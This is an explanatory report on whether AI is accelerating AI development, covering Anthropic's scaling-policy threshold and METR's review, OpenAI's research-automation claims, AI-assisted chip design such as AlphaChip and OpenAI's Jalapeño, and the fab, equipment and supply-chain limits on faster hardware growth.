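Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI and not to more compute or other inputs. According to 80,000 Hours, the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring AI activity throughout its own development work.

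In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

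In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also thinks the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

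Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and its position changed quickly between filings. In early November, it warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that in a second amendment, filed on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold. The company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its observations of current models.

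One day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the model did not meet the threshold, although Anthropic was uncertain. As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible. The policy covers both expected and observed progress, so a company can meet the threshold before any of its released models does.

METR's 1.9 and Anthropic's threshold also have different baselines. METR compares recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If 2024 and 2025 were slow years for Anthropic, the same recent progress would be a smaller speedup under the policy. Cotra still thought on 6 November, based on METR's report and the policy, that the company had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's determination four days later supports her conclusion. But the determination is the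 company's own forward-looking judgement, so it doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

The share offering gives Anthropic mixed incentives, because a product that speeds up the company's own research may attract investors but alarm regulators and the public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. METR's independence helps counter these incentives, although it received its evidence from Anthropic and could publish only what Anthropic allowed.

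Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stood against its scaling policy.

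Publishing a detailed account of which tasks AI speeds up most would help Anthropic's competitors. But outsiders would need that account to judge whether the acceleration will continue, because it would show whether the gains come from parts of research that Anthropic can keep automating or from a few bottlenecks that it has now removed.

### OpenAI's claims

OpenAI's claims about automated research also describe what its systems can do more than how fast the company is progressing. On 6 September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. A person still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The company's next goal is an automated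 AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes it as saying it is "making strong progress".

On 17 November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy. In the framework's April 2025 version, a model reaches High if it helps about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, "Critical", includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

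The two companies' warnings are therefore hard to compare. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's High level depends on how much help a model provides, so a company could reach it without improving its models any faster, for instance if its researchers were all waiting for chips. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether OpenAI's research has sped up by a similar amount.

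## AI in chip design, from AlphaChip to design agents

The evidence so far has mostly concerned better software on existing chips. As part of the chip-technology loop, AI also helps engineers design new chips, including some that will run future AI models. A better design does not help AI research until a factory has made the chip in large numbers, so the strength of this loop depends on how much of the time between chip generations is spent on design.

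### From specification to layout

Chip design starts with a specification, a document that sets out what the chip must do and how fast. Architects divide the chip into parts, such as memories and arithmetic units, and decide how they work together. Engineers describe the parts in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which resembles a computer program and defines what happens at each tick of the chip's clock. Verification engineers run this code in simulation to look for mistakes. Software translates the RTL into logic gates, places the gates on the chip and draws the wires between them. After final checks, known as sign-off, the team sends the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

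*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the time to bring a new leading-edge chip to market at 18 to 36 months and the cost at well over $400 million, even with hundreds of engineers. Less advanced chips take 12 to 24 months to design, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*. Verification often accounts for more than half of the spending, because a mistake can require a second tape-out, and each tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars.

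The stages overlap and have no fixed lengths. For example, if signals take too long to cross the finished layout, engineers may have to rewrite RTL that they have already tested. Richard Ho, who leads hardware development at OpenAI, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that going from first RTL to tape-out used to take roughly 18 months to two years.

| Stage | Work | Effect of AI so far |
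|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Deciding what the chip contains | Helps to explore options, but people decide |
| RTL | Describing each part in code | Agents write and improve code, which saves months |
| Verification | Looking for mistakes in simulation | Agents write tests and trace faults |
| Placement and routing | Positioning gates and wires | Some placement work takes hours instead of weeks |
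| Sign-off | Final timing and electrical checks | Little, as teams still rely on standard software |

### AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip learned to do part of the placement stage. It places macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. Macros that exchange a lot of data should be close together, but crowding them leaves too little room for wires. Even 20 macros on a grid with 400 positions allow about 10^52 arrangements, so no computer can try them all.

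Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues treated the task as a game in which each move places one macro. They described the method in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and published it in *Nature* the following year. A neural network chooses a position for each macro based on the unfinished layout. Once all the macros are in place, a simpler algorithm arranges the small logic cells around them, and the program scores the result by its estimated wire length and congestion. Reinforcement learning then makes the moves that led to good scores more likely. AlphaChip needs many attempts to learn this way, and *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) attributes the inefficiency to the lack of reward for individual moves. But a network trained on earlier chips can apply some of what it learned to a new one.

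The *Nature* paper claimed that AlphaChip could match or beat human layouts in under six hours. A Google design team had spent several weeks adjusting layouts with commercial software. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it had used AlphaChip for three generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* claims that it was used for four generations and reduced months of work to hours.

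Even if the claims are correct, AlphaChip speeds up only a small part of the chip design process. Saving six weeks would shorten a two-year design project by about 6%, or less if other work was going on at the same time.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested AlphaChip against simulated annealing, a technique from 1983. Simulated annealing starts with any layout and repeatedly tries random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every improvement, and it keeps a change that worsens the score by Δ with probability

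e^(−Δ/T)

where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. A change with Δ = 1 has a 37% chance of surviving when T is 1, but less than 0.01% when T is 0.1. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search to escape from layouts that no small change can improve.

Cheng's team found that annealing generally did better than AlphaChip. The chip-design researcher Igor Markov separately argued that AlphaChip also lagged behind human designers and commercial software, and that the *Nature* paper left out details needed to reproduce its results.

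Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that Cheng's team had not run the method properly. They said the team had skipped pre-training on earlier chips, used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested the method on outdated chip designs.

Cheng's team has since answered part of this by also testing the pre-trained network that Google released in August 2024, in a later revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). On a design with 532 macros for a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, annealing still produced shorter wires in a fraction of the time and with less computing power. Defenders of AlphaChip point out that it has handled blocks with more than 500 macros in production, which shows that it works at this size but not that it works better than annealing.

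Google can train AlphaChip on its own unpublished chip designs, so AlphaChip may do better inside Google than outside it. The public tests are still good evidence against a large general advantage over older methods.

### Small changes to circuits

AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to suggest changes to programs, has altered a TPU's RTL. Novikov and colleagues report that it removed unnecessary bits from a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices. Engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. However, the software that translates RTL into gates independently made the same saving, so the change probably made little difference to the finished chip.

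A more original result came from Berkeley, where Borivoje Nikolić and Sagar Karandikar worked on ArchAgent, a system built on AlphaEvolve's framework. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache and need a rule for what to discard when it fills up. In two days, ArchAgent found a rule that made processors 5.3% faster on Google's workloads than the previous best rule did, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. On an older benchmark, where researchers had already found the easy improvements, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%, which is about 50 times less progress per day.

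### Agents that design whole processors

Speeding up one stage of chip design has limited benefit, so some companies now use AI agents for the entire process. Krishna and colleagues at the startup Verkor gave their agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word specification for a simple processor core. The agent produced a complete layout within twelve hours.

The agent first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it. It then wrote the RTL for each part, tested the parts separately and ran whole programs on the simulated processor. It compared every step with Spike, a reference simulator for this type of processor. In one test, the third value the processor stored was wrong. The agent traced the fault to an instruction the processor should have discarded after jumping to another part of the program. Once the tests passed, the agent generated layouts, measured how long signals took to pass through them,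 and revised the RTL to make the processor faster.

The finished core, VerCore, runs at 1.48 GHz in simulation, short of the specified 1.6 GHz. It is roughly as fast as a budget laptop processor from 2011. Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that no factory had made the core and that the layout used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. The core is also so small that about 160,000 copies of its 70-by-70-micrometre layout would fit on a large AI chip of 800 square millimetres.

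The underlying language models sometimes treated RTL as ordinary software, which runs line by line, although the parts of a circuit work in parallel. In one case the agent assumed fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster. It corrected such errors once it had the timing reports. It also needed a very precise specification. Without a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, it sometimes designed a significantly worse processor. Krishna and colleagues therefore expect experienced architects to remain essential. They predict teams using such agents will finish even the most complex chips in three to six months, but a small core that exists only in simulation is weak evidence for that.

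Other agent-designed processors have run on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop, while AI agents did the detailed design and testing. The records list 115 simulations, 40 FPGA implementations and 4 runs on a physical board.

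The startup Architect Labs says that its AI took under two weeks to design and verify the logic of an AI chip called Redwood, after two human architects had written the specification. Redwood can run models with more than a billion parameters, but it too exists only on an FPGA. The company projects that a manufactured version would deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia system, but nobody has manufactured one.

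### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best-documented case of AI agents helping to design an AI chip that has been manufactured. It is an inference chip, which runs trained models. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that OpenAI's team averaged fewer than 100 people and that Broadcom mainly handled physical design and manufacturing.

OpenAI took nine months to get from the first RTL to tape-out, about half as long as Ho's older baseline. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* compares these nine months with the usual two to three years from concept to tape-out, which overstates the gain because the nine months exclude the architecture work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the whole period from the first hiring to tape-out at about 16 months, or 44% to 67% of the usual two to three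 years.

AI was not the only reason for the difference. The team was also experienced and avoided difficult features such as stacking layers of chips. Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* reports that AI mostly sped up the code-writing stages, partly because engineers used a tool that made hardware design look more like programming. The physical layout still depended largely on Broadcom and human engineers. OpenAI used the industry's standard software for sign-off.

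In OpenAI's comparisons with human designs, reported by Tom's Hardware, AI also reduced the area of the matrix units by 10% and improved one type of multiplier by 56%. When the first chips arrived in May 2026, OpenAI's models helped to program them. Within about 40 hours, an attention routine went from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical speed. The low starting point explains much of this gain, but engineers have to do such work before a new chip is useful, so AI can shorten the time needed after manufacture as well as before it.

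In OpenAI's own tests, published in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as comparable Nvidia systems. A company with a limited power supply could therefore run more AI researchers. But OpenAI built Jalapeño for inference and, as HotHardware notes, still depends heavily on Nvidia's chips for training. The chip does less, then, to relieve a shortage of compute for experiments on training methods. OpenAI planned to start using it in data centres by the end of 2026.

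### Products and promises

The companies that sell chip-design software have also announced agents. Synopsys customers have used its earlier AI tool, DSO.ai, in more than 100 production tape-outs. The company plans to make its new agents generally available by the end of 2026, with people still approving the work at set checkpoints, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. Its rival Cadence calls its agent "fully autonomous" in a press release excerpted in Evertiq's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (2026). Neither description shows how much design time the agents save.

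Goldie and Mirhoseini have left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to use AI to design better chips and use those chips to train better AI. Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* describes the company's goal as shortening chip design from years to weeks. Semicon Leaders Asia's *Ricursive Intelligence Raises $300M in Series A Funding* (2026) puts the company's value at $4 billion, less than two months after its public launch. It had fewer than ten employees at the time. The valuation reflects investors' hopes for the company and isn't evidence that the loop already works.

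### Moore's law and the number of researchers

Computers have helped to design computers for decades. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that the largest desktop processors had more than two billion transistors, far too many to design without software. One might expect this software to have reduced the number of researchers that chip companies need.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip, the regular pattern known as Moore's law, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports the same trend, from an earlier version of the paper, as a fall in research productivity of about 6.8% a year.

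Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that an 18-fold increase in researchers is modest for what they achieved. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, a gain of some 32 million times. That works out to only about 12% more researchers for each doubling.

This makes the evidence much more favourable to acceleration than it first seems. Density doubled 25 times while research effort doubled about 4.2 times, so r is about 6, far above the estimates for AI software. If chip researchers were programs running on the chips they designed, each doubling of density could double their number, while the next doubling would require only 12% more of them. But the industry achieved this r while also spending ever more on laboratories, test production and factories, which extra AI researchers would not provide.

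### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky had used a similar argument against a forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's graph extended Moore's law, at its usual pace, to computers a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the pace should stay the same once such machines could do the research. He argued that engineers produce each doubling, so faster engineers should produce it sooner.

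He illustrated this with a calculation he calls naive. It uses Solomonoff's toy case of researchers who run on the computers they design, but with a first doubling of 18 months instead of two years. The doublings take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, which add up to 36 months.

Kurzweil suggested that chip research might get harder as quickly as the researchers improved. The historical figures count against this. If each doubling requires 12% more work than the last, successive doublings take 18, 10.1, 5.7 months and so on, for a total of 41 months. If new chips let a company run more researchers rather than faster ones, some of the extra work is wasted, and with λ = 0.7 the total rises to about 54 months, which would still be an explosion.

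These totals all assume that every part of a chip generation gets shorter when the researchers speed up, but AI might shorten only the design stage. The table compares Yudkowsky's original calculation with a case in which a generation starts as 9 months of design and 9 months of manufacturing and testing, and only the design gets faster.

| Length of generation, in months | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All together |
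|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything speeds up | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 36 |
| Only design speeds up | 18 | 13.5 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 9.6 | no limit |

By month 36, the second case has completed two doublings, as many as human researchers would have completed at their old pace. Generations eventually take a little over 9 months each, which makes progress about twice as fast as before. It hardly accelerates further, because the generation time can't fall below the part that AI leaves unchanged.

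Even the second row is optimistic, since it assumes every new design doubles the chip's speed. The doublings in Moore's law came largely from new manufacturing processes that made transistors smaller. A better design on an existing process usually gains less. Doubling a chip's density would take almost seven successive 10% reductions in area, each harder than the last.

Ho expects the same limit in practice. He says OpenAI can design chips very quickly but doubts it will design one right after another, because the underlying technology won't be ready. Replacing a whole fleet isn't worth it for a chip that is only 2% better than the last.

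Yudkowsky argues against treating the pace of Moore's law as fixed by imagining researchers who think a million times as fast as people. They would experience a year of thought every 31 seconds, so it is hard to believe that they would still need 18 months to design their next computer. This argument is strong for design, and such researchers might also find ways to shorten manufacturing. But Yudkowsky accepts that they would also need faster tools and sensors, which they would have to build first.

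## Building and running a leading-edge chip factory

After tape-out, a chip design goes to a factory, or fab. Most leading-edge AI chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It takes months to make a chip, years to build a fab, and longer still to develop a new manufacturing process. These delays limit how soon better designs or more production can benefit AI research.

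### From finished design to data centre

The first step is to make the masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. A leading-edge chip needs dozens of them, and making the full set takes several weeks.

Lithography machines then use the masks to project the patterns onto a wafer, a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Between patterns, other machines etch material away, add new layers and polish the surface. A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps in about three months. This is consistent with TSMC's inventory, which was worth 87 days of production at the end of June, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). That is only a rough check, because inventory also includes raw materials and finished goods, and the start of a new process had pushed the figure up from 80 days.

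Wafers spend much of this time waiting for machines. In the simplest queueing model, where wafers arrive at random, the average wait is u/(1−u) times the processing time, where u is the share of time the machine is busy. The average wait is therefore four times the processing time if the machine is busy 80% of the time, and nine times at 90%. Real fabs plan better than this, but their wafers also wait longer when machines are busier. When chips are scarce, a company keeps its machines as busy as possible, so each wafer takes longer to finish.

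Machines then cut the wafer into chips. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. TSMC's CoWoS packaging process mounts the processor and the HBM on a base with very fine wiring. Packaging and testing take several more weeks. Memory companies can make the HBM while the processors are being made, but TSMC can't finish a package until every part has arrived.

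A new design needs more time to reach data centres. Engineers have to test the first samples and write software for them, and the fab has to process more wafers to make the chip in large numbers. OpenAI planned about seven months for this work on its Jalapeño chip. The data centre must also be ready. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, says the company checks on its customers' buildings and racks so that its chips don't end up in storage.

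### Halving design time

Suppose engineers need 18 months to get from the first code to tape-out. Masks, wafers and packaging for the first samples take another 5 months, and testing and volume production take 7, as OpenAI planned. The chip generation would then take 30 months in total.

| | Design | First samples | Testing and volume production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 18 | 5 | 7 | 30 months |
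| Design time halved | 9 | 5 | 7 | 21 months |
| Design takes no time | 0 | 5 | 7 | 12 months |

Halving design time would shorten each chip generation by 30%, so a company could complete about 1.4 times as many generations in the same period. Even instant design would allow only 2.5 times as many.

AI can also save manufacturing time by preventing mistakes. If the first samples have a serious fault, the company needs new masks and wafers, which adds about five months. An AI system that finds the fault before tape-out would avoid that delay, saving more than half as much time as halving the design work would.

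These savings apply to a new chip on an existing process. A chip that depends on the next process can't enter production until that process is ready, and designing the chip in half the time doesn't make the process ready any sooner. TSMC began volume production of its 3-nanometre process in late 2022 and of its 2-nanometre process, N2, in late 2025. It plans to start production of the next one, A14, in 2028.

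### Why a new process needs physical trials

A process is the full recipe for making chips, including the materials, the order of the steps and the settings of every machine. Wei says it takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, build the capacity for it and reach high-volume production. He has a commercial interest in saying that there are "no shortcuts", since he was also answering questions about new competitors, but TSMC's own schedules give his claim some support.

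A14 should be 10 to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. It should also fit close to 20% more transistors into the same area. At 20% per process, density would take almost four processes, or roughly a decade, to double. Over the past half-century, it doubled about every two years. The previous section's estimate of about 6 for the returns to chip research comes from that faster period, so it may overstate what additional researchers could achieve now.

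Engineers have to make test wafers because many of the steps interact. Heating one layer can damage the layer beneath it, and a trace of contamination can ruin a transistor a few atoms thick. Simulations help predict some of these effects but need measurements from real wafers. The effects of new materials and structures are especially hard to predict. For example, TSMC's A16 process moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, so data from older processes are less useful.

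A process also has to produce enough working chips. The share that works is the yield. If faults occur at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a chip of area A has none with probability

e^(−A·D)

At D = 0.1, a phone chip of 1 cm² has a 90% chance of working, but an AI chip of 8 cm² has only a 45% chance. Halving the number of faults raises the AI chip's yield to 67%, so the same fab produces about 50% more working chips. (Real AI chips do better than the formula suggests because designers include spare circuits.)

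In July 2026, TSMC reported a yield of close to 90% for a 256-megabit test memory made on its A14 process. At the same fault density, a chip ten times as large would have a yield of only about 35%. To raise the yield, engineers examine failed chips, look for the cause, change a step and process more wafers. If each round takes three months, there is time for just under six between that report and the start of 2028. The real number is higher because development wafers can be processed ahead of other wafers and engineers can test some steps separately, but they still have to wait for each result.

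AI could make these rounds more productive. It can rule out bad options in simulation, find defects in microscope images, spot machines drifting out of adjustment and choose more informative experiments. Better scheduling would also reduce the time wafers spend in queues. If engineers needed three full rounds instead of six, they would save nine months.

Some of the waiting would remain even with perfect analysis. Layers take time to grow, and materials need time in a furnace. To check whether a chip will last for years, engineers speed up its ageing with heat and high voltage, but a standard test still takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. AI could reduce the number of these tests by predicting their results, but skipping them for a process with new materials would be a large risk for a company.

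### TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Taiwan

On TSMC's Q1 2026 earnings call, Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring to full output. TSMC's Arizona fabs have taken longer to start production than its Taiwan fabs.

Construction of the first Arizona fab began in April 2021, according to Blackridge Research's *TSMC Arizona Fab*. TSMC planned to start production in 2024, but a shortage of workers delayed the project. The Arizona Technology Council reported that in April 2024 the fab began making engineering wafers, which test the process before customers' chips go into production. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps Up Overseas Expansion* (2025) cites TSMC as saying that volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024. The case study *Epilogue* (2026) puts high-volume production in early 2025 and describes the fab as roughly a year late. Both report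 that early yields were similar to those in Taiwan.

TSMC's second Arizona fab shows that getting a chip factory into production can take years after the building is finished. In December 2022, TSMC announced that construction had started and that production would begin in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). GPEC's *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab* (2024) reports that builders raised the last steel beam in February 2024. They had finished construction by April 2025. But *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of TSMC's October results, reports that the company was still installing machines and now planned volume production for the third quarter of 2027.

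| Fab | Construction began | Volume production | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 18 in Tainan, Taiwan, first phase | January 2018 | second quarter of 2020 | about 2¼ years |
| First Arizona fab | April 2021 | fourth quarter of 2024 | about 3½ years |
| Second Arizona fab | by December 2022 | third quarter of 2027 (planned) | at least 4½ years |

Location explains part of the difference. TSMC puts its newest process in Taiwan first, because the production engineers need to work closely with its researchers there. On current plans, 3-nanometre production will start in Arizona almost five years after it started in Tainan.

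Money and demand also affect how soon a fab starts production. The US government agency NIST had listed 2028 as the start of production at the second Arizona fab, and TSMC brought the date forward as demand for AI chips grew. Wei says the timing of later fabs also depends on the market. The Arizona schedule therefore isn't the fastest possible, although some of the time TSMC could save would come from starting work sooner after the building is finished.

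Robots would help most where workers are scarce. TSMC said in 2022 that more than 10,000 construction workers had helped to build the site. A robot workforce of that size could work day and night, but would still have to wait for machines that only a few companies can make.

### The supply chain behind a fab

The most specialised of these machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the smallest patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. The machines fire a laser at droplets of tin to produce the light, then direct it with some of the most precise mirrors ever made. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML earned €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to about €240 million each.

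OC3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026) reports that ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025. ASML (2026) puts its 2026 capacity at around 65 machines of the standard, low-NA type. It plans to add 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% in 2028, which would bring annual output to about 85 and then 110. If output kept growing by 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years, it would reach about 185 machines in 2030, nearly three times the 2026 level, though ASML has not promised this.

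ASML expects demand for its machines to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and some customers are already interested in ordering for 2030. TSMC foresees no bottleneck in its own expansion because it arranges deliveries with suppliers well in advance. The shortage may therefore mostly affect companies that order later.

The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that the company plans to raise output by shortening its tests and converting clean-room space from research and development to production. This could increase the number of chips in the next few years but slow development of later machines. The chip-production and chip-technology loops can therefore compete for the same resources. New machines also take years to enter wide use. ASML already sells a more precise type, high-NA, but TSMC plans to adopt it only from 2030, when it expects the technology to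 be mature and cheap enough.

Packaging is also in short supply. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed competitors that could take some of the work. TSMC has budgeted $60 to $64 billion for investment in 2026, of which 10 to 20% is for packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

AI packages are also getting larger. Engineers measure their size in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that TSMC makes packages of 5.5 reticles with a yield above 98% and plans packages of 14 reticles with up to 20 HBM stacks for 2028. If a package with ten parts has a yield of 98%, each part must attach correctly 99.8% of the time. At the same rate, a package with 24 parts would have a yield of 95%, and each failure could waste a larger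 number of expensive chips.

Memory was also scarce in late 2026. AI data centres had driven up demand, and rising memory prices had begun to hurt sales of cheaper phones and computers. HBM and ordinary memory start in the same kind of fab, so a company that makes more of one often has to make less of the other until it can expand. Memory companies are investing heavily. According to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), ASML expected its sales of machines for making memory to grow by 75% in 2026, compared with 25% for advanced logic chips. However, memory companies need fab space for the new machines, and both they and TSMC buy EUV machines from ASML.

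Fabs and data centres both need a lot of electricity. Taiwan imports most of its fuel, and during the Middle East crisis in April 2026, TSMC said that the government had secured natural gas supplies through at least May and that the company expected no disruption in the near term. In the United States, local opposition has already stopped some data centres. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and the size of the economy as possible limits on the future growth of computing. More efficient chips would ease the power problem. If A14 does the same work with 25 to 30% less power, a data centre could do 33 to 43% more computing with the same supply.

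| Input | Late 2026 | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Fabs | TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects | new 3-nanometre fabs in 2027 and 2028 |
| EUV machines | around 65 a year | about 85 in 2027, perhaps 110 in 2028 |
| Packaging | shortage limits TSMC's customers | packages 2.5 times as large in 2028 |
| Memory | scarce and expensive | machine purchases up about 75% in 2026 |
| Electricity | varies by region | depends on new power plants, grid connections and permits |

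Each AI system needs all of the inputs, so the scarcest one determines how many systems companies can install. Extra wafers would not help if memory ran short.

Most of the supply in 2030 will come from fabs that already exist or are under construction. By Wei's figures, a fab TSMC starts building in early 2027 would reach full output between 2030 and 2032. Wei expects demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030, though he is unsure whether it will dip before then.

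### Whether the hardware loops could accelerate

In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, the physicist Damon Binder argues that an economy with free labour from AI and robots could double about once a year. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches the same figure, compared with a few decades per doubling today. It argues that AI capable of cognitive work could soon do physical work too, because the machinery needed is relatively easy to build.

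The first part of Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calculates the fastest rate at which the existing stock of factories and machines could reproduce itself. It uses American data on what 398 industries buy from one another, how much equipment each needs and how quickly that equipment wears out.

An economy with only one product illustrates the method. Suppose that making one unit a year uses up a units of material and requires equipment worth b units, and that a share δ (delta) of the equipment wears out each year. If the economy reinvests everything it can, it grows at the rate

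g = (1 − a)/b − δ

With invented values of a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, the growth rate is 0.73 and the economy doubles in about 11 months. But this version assumes that new equipment starts work immediately. If the economy has to pay for it T years in advance, the growth rate is the solution of

1 − a = b · (g + δ) · e^(g·T)

| Delay before new equipment works | Time for the economy to double |
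|---|---|
| none | 11 months |
| 1 year | 19 months |
| 2½ years | 28 months |

If the delay is as long as it takes to build a fab, the economy in this example takes more than twice as long to double. Spreading the payments over the construction period would reduce the effect, and robots might build fabs faster. For fabs to double every year, equipment would probably have to be much cheaper and construction much faster.

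Doubling every year is very fast, but it is still exponential growth. For the doubling time to shorten, better technology has to reduce the equipment or material each unit requires. In the version without a delay, if b falls by 10% with each doubling, the first three doublings take about 11, 10 and 9 months. Chip production could speed up this way if AI researchers found better manufacturing processes while robots built more fabs. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues showed that feedback loops can accelerate together even when each would slow down alone.

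Binder doesn't regard raw materials as a hard limit. He also expects a fast-growing economy to prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure. If output doubles every year, making a building last fifty years is wasteful, because a flimsier one would leave more resources for machines now. Some living organisms reproduce far faster than any factory, which suggests that physics allows much faster growth than current industry achieves. But chip production requires parts such as the mirrors in EUV machines, which organisms don't have to make, so the comparison is weak evidence of how soon chip factories could grow that fast.

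One objection is that somebody has to build the robots first. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up* that production would take time to catch up even if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Each robot needs components from other factories, which would also need to expand. Robots also contain chips, so the first large robot workforce would compete with data centres for some of the same supplies.

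A calculation for the whole economy can also hide shortages of particular skills and equipment. Thousands of plants can supply steel and concrete, but only ASML makes EUV machines. It plans to grow by 30% a year, even though its customers want more machines than it can make. This suggests that the most specialised parts of the chip industry can't currently double every year.

However, ASML's plans don't show what a fully automated industry could do. Its growth depends on skilled people, whom companies can't copy. Chip companies also fear building too much. Wei says each customer tells him the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because their forecasts add up to more demand than he believes in. Companies with free labour and more certain demand would expand faster.

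Cunningham and colleagues note that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions for acceleration are met. Binder replies that the economy could still double about once a year under heavy regulation, and that competition would make it hard for any country to keep growth low. The competition argument is more convincing for national governments than for a town deciding whether to accept a factory.

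Rapid growth is plausible once robots can do most physical work, but that doesn't mean the transition would take only months. Today's factories would have to build the first robots, and today's suppliers would have to make the machines for the first new fabs.

### What existing chips allow in the meantime

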